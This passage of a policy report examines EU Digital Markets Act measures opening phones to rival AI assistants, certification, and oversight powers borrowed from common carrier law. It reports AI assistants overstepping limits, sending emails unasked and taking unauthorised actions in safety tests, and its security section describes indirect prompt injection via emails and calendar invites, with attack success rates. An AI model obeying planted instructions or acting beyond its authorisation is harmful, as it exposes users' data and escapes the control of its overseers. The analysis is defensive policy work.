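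The July decision partly met Apple's complaint about vetting. Apple thought the draft left Google almost no way to exclude a dishonest developer. But in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, the economist Fiona Scott Morton (2026) read the same draft as letting Google set eligibility criteria so that only responsible companies got access.

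Năsulea and Năsulea (2026) warn in *The DMA Compliance Trap*, a paper for the think-tank network EPICENTER, that the EU is regulating AI "into insecurity". They call these the first DMA proceedings aimed directly at AI and expect them to set a precedent well beyond Europe, in which case a mistake in the security rules could spread to other countries. The paper was published on April 9, before the draft measures, so it could not assess the certification scheme.

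### How hidden instructions mislead an assistant

Google and Apple both emphasise the risk of indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an assistant will read. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page or email as text, and it cannot always tell which instructions it should follow. If the traveller asks her assistant to summarise her inbox, it might read an email containing a sentence, which she may never see, that tells assistants to forward her recent messages to a stranger.

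The damage from a successful deception depends on what the assistant can do. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that theft becomes possible when an assistant has access to private data, reads material from outsiders, and can send information out. A thief can gain much less from an assistant that lacks even one of these. The context features in the Commission's decision supply the first two, and the action features supply the third. The features that make a rival assistant useful therefore also increase the damage a deception can do.

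Apple cites a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot, disclosed in January 2026, that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal personal data after a single click. In August 2025, Israeli researchers showed that instructions in a calendar invitation could make Gemini operate devices in the user's home, including a boiler. Google strengthened its protections after the researchers reported the problem.

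One of the studies Apple cites, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026), reports on a public competition to mislead 13 leading models. Competitors made about 272,000 attempts, and roughly 3% succeeded. Every model was misled at least some of the time, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

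These rates come from people trying hard to break the models, so they don't measure how often an ordinary email would succeed. But if each attempt were independent, a persistent attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts at a rate of 0.5%, and in about eight at 8.5%. A few hundred emails cost almost nothing to send, although an operator is more likely to notice a long series of attempts than a single one.

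Safeguards around a model also help. When Anthropic tested an early version of its browser assistant in 2025, added protections cut the share of attacks that worked from 23.6% to 11.2%. Later that year, it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer protections. The tests differed, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but the drop is encouraging. Newer models have since replaced these and may resist attacks better. Even a 1% rate would be concerning for an assistant that reads every message on millions of phones.

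An assistant can also exceed its instructions without anyone deceiving it. Bologa cites a researcher's report in *Nature* that ChatGPT sent emails from the researcher's account after being told only to "continue". She also cites cyber tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately weakened the safeguards and found no resulting harm, so the tests are weak evidence of how ordinary phone assistants behave. They are still a reason to check whether an assistant keeps to its task, as well as whether outsiders can fool it.

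### Do rivals add to the danger?

Much of this evidence concerns the products of very large companies. Microsoft made the Copilot product that had the weakness, the calendar trick worked on Google's Gemini, and another of Apple's examples involved excessive default permissions on a Google cloud platform. In the public competition, a Google model was the easiest to mislead and an Anthropic model the hardest. The risk of hidden instructions is therefore a good reason to restrict what every assistant can do, rather than restricting only rivals.

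Whether rivals add risk depends on how people use them. A traveller who replaces Gemini with a better-protected assistant becomes safer, but one who keeps both and lets both read her email becomes less safe. If a malicious message had a 2% chance of misleading one assistant and a 0.5% chance of misleading the other, it would have about a 2.5% chance of misleading at least one, assuming the two failed independently. Two companies would also hold copies of her data. The Commission expects people to use different assistants for different tasks, so giving several assistants access to the same data could become common.

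The largest extra risk probably comes from little-known developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have strong reasons not to steal their users' passwords, but another developer might release a supposed assistant for that purpose. This fear is realistic because criminals have long robbed bank accounts by abusing Android's accessibility tools, which let approved apps read the screen and press buttons for people with disabilities. Since those tools already provide a way in, refusing access to rival assistants would not prevent all such theft.

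Scott Morton argues that three points together "effectively demolish" Apple's privacy argument: people who install an assistant are asking it to read their email and answer their messages, Apple has already let Google into the iPhone by basing the new Siri on Gemini models, and gatekeepers can set standards for everyone else.

Her three points weaken the argument that opening phones to rival assistants harms security and privacy, but they don't defeat it. A user who asks an assistant for help with email has not agreed to let it follow instructions in a stranger's message. By her own account, Apple says it will keep personal data out of the cloud and discard it after use, which is quite different from giving another company's app direct access. Her point about standards is the strongest, and the July decision adopted a version of it.

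She is more persuasive about the harm of keeping rivals out. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it has no other good way to reach them. She thinks Google is repeating the method it used to build its search monopoly. She notes that the Commission and the US Department of Justice tried for more than a decade to discipline Google's conduct in search and remedy the monopoly, largely without success. ChatGPT became popular without this access, but it is less clear that an assistant could stay popular without it once people expect assistants to operate their other apps.

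Bologa takes a position between the two sides. She points out that a rival can improve privacy, for example by processing data on the phone or collecting less of it, but that it needs the same access to the calendar and tools as Gemini to offer that choice. But a user may understand why an assistant wants to hear a conversation and still be unable to judge whether it will keep the recording safe. Google's warnings may be right even though it has a commercial interest in making them, so she wants regulators to test them.

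She proposes testing each applicant with a malicious meeting invitation, an attempt to send data to a service the user hasn't approved, and a calendar permission the user has withdrawn. Gemini would face the same tests, and the decision already requires Google's own services to meet the same eligibility conditions.

Tests like these could let outsiders check whether an assistant is "adequately hardened." Suppose a certifier tried the same 1,000 attacks on an applicant and on Gemini. If 20 worked on Gemini and 25 on the applicant, the gap could easily be chance, and Google would have no good reason to refuse the applicant access. If 60 worked on the applicant, it would clearly be weaker. The certifier would have to keep some attacks secret and replace them often, because developers could otherwise train their assistants to pass. Matching Gemini also shouldn't be the only standard, since both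 assistants might be unsafe.

Apple proposes a different design, in which rival assistants would send their requests to a trusted agent built into the operating system. If Claude had to tell the hotel about a late arrival, Apple's agent would check that the traveller had asked for this and then send the message itself. Claude would never have free access to her inbox. This could stop many attacks, including some that fool the rival completely.

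But it would also place Apple's software between every rival and its users. Apple would see what people asked other assistants, and its agent could be slow or overcautious with some of those assistants. The design would be easier to accept if Siri had to send its requests through the same checks and got no quicker answers. Apple promises rivals equivalent ways to open their assistants and display results, but the decisive issue is whether Siri would also lose its direct access.

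The same reasoning applies to Android. Google can protect users from a risky feature without discriminating by limiting it for every assistant, including Gemini. If Google accepts a risk from Gemini but objects to the same risk from Claude, it needs evidence that Claude is more dangerous.

### The appeal and the missing Siri

Google asked the EU's General Court on September 28, 2026 to annul all or part of the Android decision. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, still listed the action, Case T-639/26, as pending in early December. Google is also challenging a separate order, issued the same day in July as the Android decision, to share search data with competitors. Google's competition director, Oliver Bethell, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. He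 also warned of irreversible harm, but that warning concerned people's search histories, not the opening of Android to assistants. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports Google's reply that Android is already open.

Google must publish its draft certification terms by February, even while the appeal is pending. Those terms will be the first public evidence of whether it intends to use certification mainly to stop dangerous assistants or to slow competing ones.

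In June 2026 Apple announced that it would delay the new Siri on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and blamed the DMA. Scott Morton reports that the Commission had apparently told Apple it could offer the new Siri only if it opened the same iOS features to rivals. Apple was still not offering it in the EU in July.

Apple can probably comply without opening iPhones to rival assistants if it withholds Siri in Europe, because Article 6(7) gives rivals only the access that a gatekeeper's own services have. European iPhone owners avoid the new risks but also go without the new assistant, whether from Apple or from a competitor with equal access. Scott Morton expects the law to draw AI companies to Europe because they could count on reaching users there, and thinks Apple will give way if Android phones start to offer a better choice of assistants. Android phones can't offer that choice until Google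 opens Android, and Google may wait until August 2027 to do so.

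## What oversight would such duties give public authorities?

The European Commission can enforce its Android order only if it can see how Google treats rival assistants. Enforcing any duty on an assistant's operator would require similar access. For example, a law that gave the hotel in Lyon a right to fair consideration would have to let some authority inspect the assistant. Officials could use that access to find unsafe or disloyal assistants, but they might also use it to influence what assistants tell people.

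### The powers that came with carrier status

American telephone regulation shows how much supervision an access duty can bring. Title 47 of the U.S. Code, *Telecommunications*, still contains most of the powers Congress gave the FCC, although the agency has waived some of them for particular services.

| Power | What the statute provides | Counterpart for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Filed terms | Carriers publish their charges and practices and give up to 120 days' notice of changes | Published admission conditions, commissions and main ranking criteria |
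| Suspension | The FCC can hold back a new charge or practice for up to five months during a hearing | Power to hold back a new commission or switch off an unsafe function |
| Uniform accounts | Carriers record costs and income in a form the FCC sets | Separate accounts for commissions, advertising and the operator's own services |
| Inspection | The FCC can examine a carrier's records and correspondence at any time | Access to the model's instructions, action logs and test results |
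| Complaints | Anyone can complain, and the FCC must investigate if the carrier does not put things right | Complaints from hotels, users and rival operators |
| Approval to withdraw | Carriers need a certificate before ending or reducing service to a community | Notice before an operator closes an interface that services rely on |

Filed terms would mostly govern prices and access. A hotel that paid the published 12% commission could prove a breach by showing that a favoured chain paid 8%. Published ranking criteria would reveal much less about disloyalty, because "price, location and reviews" could describe almost any shortlist.

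Notice periods could make assistants less safe. Four months' notice followed by a five-month suspension would delay a change for about nine months, but an operator that discovers its assistant can be tricked into leaking email has to fix the flaw the same day. A law could apply the waiting period only to commercial terms and let operators make safety changes immediately and explain them afterwards.

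Accounts would help regulators detect disloyalty. If they showed that one hotel chain provided 5% of an assistant's bookings but 40% of its commission income, that would not prove steering, but an inspector would know to test that chain's hotels first. The FCC can also demand a carrier's contracts, and the carrier has to justify any accounting entry the agency questions. With similar powers over assistants, regulators would uncover private commission agreements, whose dates an outside auditor cannot determine.

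Inspection would reveal the most about loyalty and safety. An inspector might find an instruction to prefer partner hotels, or internal tests showing that a known attack still worked. Incident reports would also help with safety. Telephone companies already have to notify the FCC of major outages within hours, and an operator could be required to report when its assistant made unauthorised purchases or sent private messages to strangers.

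Rules on complaints and withdrawal mainly protect access. The U.S. Code gives the FCC five months to decide a complaint about a carrier's charges or practices and lets harmed customers recover damages and legal fees. A startup shut out of Amazon would be better off with those rights than under Senator Warner's draft, which sets no deadline for appeals.

The U.S. Code requires a carrier to get approval before withdrawing service from a community, but not from a single customer, so a rule copied from it would not have helped Windsurf when Anthropic cut it off. The approval requirement can also be expensive. In March 2026, FCC chairman Brendan Carr cited one company's report that it spent about $6 billion a year maintaining copper lines for a shrinking number of customers (*Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, 2026). The FCC simplified the process that month but kept the requirement, according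 to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted R&O Modernizing Networks and Services* (2026). An AI operator that needed permission to retire an old, less secure model might have to keep it running.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, the supervisor looks for violations itself. In "fire alarm" oversight, it relies on the people affected to notice a problem and complain. Carrier law used both. The FCC could open an inquiry on its own initiative, while customers and rivals could check a carrier's conduct against its published terms.

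Wolters Kluwer applies the distinction to Google and finds that the Commission has moved towards police patrols. The April draft required Google to supply publishable versions of five kinds of progress report, including monthly ones. The July decision automatically requires a publishable version only of the final report on each feature. The public will see the other reports only if the Commission asks Google for publishable versions.

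The European Commission says it will monitor Google's work, particularly over the first two years, through regular reports. But a startup building an assistant might not learn that Google has left out something the startup needs until the feature is finished. If the startup had seen the monthly reports, it could have objected while the feature was still easy to change.

The July decision also gives outsiders less to test. For wake words, the draft required Google to create or open an API through which rivals could register the sound of their own phrase. The final version requires only that rivals be able to register it. Anyone can test a published interface against its documentation, but to check for an equal result, they have to compare a rival's assistant with Gemini on real phones. However, the looser wording prevents Google from complying by publishing an interface that works badly.

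ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objected that the draft's general measures amounted to "de facto public utility regulation". Less detailed rules give Google more freedom to design its product, but they require the Commission to do more inspection.

Rivals' complaints can also be unfounded, since rivals have an incentive to exaggerate. In its submission to the Commission's review of the DMA, Google (2025) complained that regulators' demands often changed in response to "unverified and abstract feedback". The Commission could ask rivals for a test that others can repeat, such as a recorded command that works in Gemini but fails in their own assistant.

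De Streel, Bourreau and colleagues (2026) find in *DMA@2* that gatekeepers' compliance reports are a poor basis for judging the Digital Markets Act's effects, and recommend that the Commission oblige gatekeepers to collect and report better data. Google, Apple and Amazon were among the organisations that contributed support or input to the project, so the recommendation is harder to dismiss as hostile to gatekeepers.

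Relying on complaints suits the duties that phone platforms owe to assistants, because a developer soon notices when Android refuses its app access. It works much less well for an assistant's duties to hotels, because overlooked hotels and overcharged travellers rarely know they have anything to complain about. Authorities would therefore have to look for disloyalty themselves, through test purchases and inspections. Operators could make complaints more useful by sending each hotel a monthly count of how often the assistant considered, shortlisted and booked it. A hotel whose shortlistings fell by half after it refused to pay a commission would then have a reason to complain.

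### Identifying assistants and recording what they do

Inspectors and services also need to know which assistant did what. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), Pattison, Boulos and colleagues propose that an assistant identify itself to each service and show who authorised it. An extension of OAuth 2.0, a standard that already lets people give one app limited access to their account in another, could make this possible. On pages that people can visit anonymously, the assistant would only have to prove that someone had authorised it, without naming the person.

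Such credentials would let the hotel in Lyon block one misbehaving assistant and keep serving the rest. But Amazon could use the same credentials to block every assistant except its own. Pattison and colleagues would therefore also require services to disclose how they treat assistants and to restrict them only in proportion to concrete risks.

Goodman warns that when one assistant passes work to another, investigators can't always trace a bad result to the assistant responsible. If each assistant recorded a shared reference number with its part of the job, investigators could at least see the order of events.

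Even a complete log doesn't show why an assistant made its choice. Suppose the log for the Lyon trip shows that the assistant searched three sites, compared 40 rooms and booked Hotel A for €150, although Hotel B had a similar room for €140. The assistant may have judged Hotel A's reviews to be better, or a commission may have swayed the choice. The log would be the same either way, and any explanation the model gave afterwards would be newly generated text, not a record of the choice.

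The log would be better evidence if the inspector could use it to repeat the decision. The operator would have to keep the user's request, the offers, its own instructions and the model version. The inspector could then run the choice 200 times with the commission mentioned in the instructions and 200 times without it. If the assistant chose Hotel A 120 times with the commission and 70 times without it, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. This method would still miss a preference that training had built into the model, so the inspector would also have to swap the hotels' names between the offers.

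Warner's bill would require records that users can read, but not necessarily records complete enough to repeat a decision. Keeping records that complete would cost more and store more private information, so a regulator might require them only for purchases above a certain price and for a random sample of the rest.

### Would a duty to serve prevent safety refusals?

A nondiscrimination duty would let an operator refuse dangerous requests, such as for help making a nerve agent, if it refused them from everyone. A duty to serve raises a harder problem because it limits the reasons an operator can give for refusing a request, even if it refuses everyone.

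Carriers could always refuse some customers. A steamboat owner, for example, could turn away troublemakers. A federal gambling law goes further and requires a telephone company to cut off a line after a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that someone is using the line for illegal betting. The company is not liable for damages for complying, and the customer can ask a court to restore the service.

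Common carriers could not always refuse lawful business they considered too dangerous. In 2009 Union Pacific asked the federal railway regulator to excuse it from carrying chlorine, which can kill people if a tank leaks, over long routes. The railway said the customers could buy chlorine closer to home, but the regulator ruled that it had to carry the shipments. Other agencies set safety rules for such shipments, but few comparable rules yet exist for an AI assistant's answers. If courts applied the same reasoning to dangerous but legal questions, an assistant's operator could lose its right to refuse them.

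Regulators can be slow to create exceptions to common carrier duties, as the FCC was with unwanted calls. For years telephone companies worried that blocking these calls would breach their duty to connect every call. The FCC confirmed in 2015 that they could offer blocking to customers who asked for it. In 2017 it let them block calls from numbers that could not be genuine, and in 2019 it let them block suspected nuisance calls by default. It classified text messages as an information service in 2018, partly so that mobile companies could keep blocking spam without being bound by a carrier's obligations.

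A law on assistants should therefore state its exceptions from the start. Pattison and colleagues list fraud, safety, other people's privacy and conduct that would be illegal for the user as legitimate reasons for a website to restrict an assistant. An operator could use the same list to decide which requests and services to refuse, but the list should also include credible risks of serious harm from lawful requests. An operator could suspend a suspected abuser at once but would have to give reasons and allow an appeal, much as the gambling law lets a customer challenge a disconnection.

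The duty proposed to benefit the hotel creates less conflict. An operator required to consider every qualified hotel could still exclude one that took payments for nonexistent rooms, but it would have to apply the same fraud rules to its partners.

### Would an operator gain a carrier's immunity?

Carrier status made railways strictly liable for lost goods, but telephone companies had little liability for what their customers said. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone* (1974), a customer used leased equipment to play defamatory recordings to anyone who called. New York's highest court held that the telephone company had not published them.

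This protection makes sense for a company that transmits other people's words without choosing them. American copyright law and the EU's Digital Services Act both protect such "conduits" only if they neither select nor change what they carry. An assistant that recommends a hotel both selects and changes information, so calling it a carrier should not protect its operator when the recommendation is false or dangerous. The operator would have a stronger claim to immunity when the assistant passes a user's message to the hotel word for word.

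Giving assistants common carrier status in the United States could also unintentionally weaken consumer protection. The FTC can act against unfair and deceptive practices, but its founding law exempts common carriers that the Communications Act covers. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the exemption applies only to their carrier services. If Congress made booking through an assistant a carrier service under that Act without changing the exemption, the FTC could lose its power over deceptive bookings. A separate statute would avoid this problem. Warner's bill takes that approach and gives enforcement to the FTC.

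### Does regulation protect the companies it regulates?

A regulator may come to serve the industry it supervises, which economists call capture. Railways are the classic example. *The Progressive Era*, published by the libertarian Mises Institute, reports that by 1879 the executives who ran railway pools wanted federal help. Pools were agreements to share traffic or income so that no member had a reason to cut prices, but they kept collapsing because members cheated.

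The Act that Congress passed in 1887 banned pools, which the railway executives had wanted most. This is strong evidence against the claim that the railways simply wrote their own regulation. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* attributes the Act partly to public feeling and pressure from organised groups.

The railways later came to accept the Interstate Commerce Commission. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish it, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision but did very little supervising. But the Commission gained real power over rates in 1906, and in 1911 it refused the railways a large general rate increase, which a captured regulator would have been unlikely to do.

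The evidence that regulation protected established companies is stronger where the Commission controlled who could enter the market. In 1935 Congress extended the Commission's authority to trucking companies. A newcomer needed permission to open a route, and established companies could object. After Congress removed most of these controls in 1980, many new companies entered and prices fell.

AT&T's history is similarly mixed. Independent companies ran about half of American telephones in 1907. In December 1913, under threat of an antitrust case, AT&T promised to let independents use its long-distance lines and to stop buying competitors without the Commission's approval. It did not have to connect its local exchanges to rival exchanges in the same town. In 1921 Congress allowed the Commission to exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law, and the Commission approved nearly all the purchases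 AT&T proposed. By the 1930s AT&T ran about four fifths of the country's telephones.

Regulation was only part of the reason telephone companies merged. In a town with two unconnected companies, a shop had to pay both to reach everyone, so many customers welcomed a merger. People who use different assistants have no such reason to want one.

The FCC also protected AT&T before it helped the company's competitors. In 1955 it upheld AT&T's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from hearing the caller. An appeals court overturned the decision the next year. In 1968, in *Carterfone*, the FCC opened the network to outside equipment.

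For assistants, the greatest danger of this kind comes from permits to enter the market, such as Android's certification and the register in Warner's bill. If certification cost €500,000 a year, it would take 0.01% of the revenue of an operator earning €5 billion and 25% of the revenue of a startup earning €2 million. A regulator could reduce the startup's disadvantage by charging according to size and asking for less evidence from assistants with limited powers. A duty that applied only to the largest operators would not burden startups in this way, but those operators would still have the most money to spend on influencing how officials interpreted it.

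### Could a government steer assistants or watch their users?

An official who can suspend an assistant can influence its answers without issuing an order, because an operator that depends on a certificate may change those answers after a private complaint from the agency that grants it. Similar pressure has occurred in other regulated industries. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator had pressed insurers to stop dealing with it and had offered one of them leniency in return. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties in order to punish speech, and let the case proceed.

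Governments already take an interest in models' output. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. That order applies to the government's own purchases, but a power to suspend assistants would affect the products everyone else uses.

Lawmakers could make such pressure harder to apply by limiting supervision to commerce. An inspector with authority over hotel bookings has no reason to examine answers about an election. The law could also require that written reasons for a suspension be published, and let a court review them quickly.

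Inspection also puts privacy at risk. The U.S. Code allows the FCC to examine carriers' records even where other laws protect the contents of messages. Its staff must keep what they learn confidential unless the agency or a court directs otherwise. A telephone company's accounts contain fairly little about its customers' lives, but an assistant's logs might include a medical question, a bank balance and a draft letter to a divorce lawyer.

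Carrier status has also made it easier for the police to listen in, because a 1994 US law requires telecommunications carriers to design their networks so that the authorities can carry out lawful wiretaps. In 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies, and the hackers reportedly reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. A central store of assistants' logs would be an even more tempting target for hackers.

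Authorities could do much of their work without reading real users' conversations. They could inspect the operator's instructions and contracts, run test accounts and collect aggregate figures. If they needed an individual's log, they could ask the user who had complained or obtain a court order. Operators could keep detailed records on users' devices where possible, but that would make it harder for investigators to study a pattern that affected thousands of people.

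### The FTC after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The FTC would enforce Senator Warner's draft. Since 1914, the law had allowed presidents to remove the agency's five commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the day Warner released his draft, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld it.

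The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that the Constitution gives this power to the president. It argued that an agency free from presidential control often becomes more dependent on Congress rather than truly independent. The dissent replied that the decision unsettled more than a century of practice that began with the Interstate Commerce Commission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

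In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Gibson Dunn expects that the White House may gain more direct influence over the FTC's consumer protection priorities. Under Warner's draft, a president could dismiss commissioners who refused to remove a disfavoured company from the register. Goodman thinks the registration requirement in particular may assume more independence than the FTC still has.

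Europe does not fully avoid the problem, because the European Commission, which enforces the DMA, is also a political body that negotiates trade with the United States, where most gatekeepers are based. De Streel and colleagues suggest that the EU might eventually create an independent agency to enforce its digital laws.

The American decision leaves Congress some ways to limit political control. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could take back some of an agency's powers, require a minimum number of commissioners before it acts, or require a supermajority vote. Congress could also give courts the final decision on removing a provider from the register. A supermajority rule would help only if the president had appointed commissioners from the other party, and a minimum number could stop the agency from working. If too few commissioners were in office, a startup that wanted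 the FTC to restore its access to Amazon would have to wait until the president nominated more and the Senate confirmed them.
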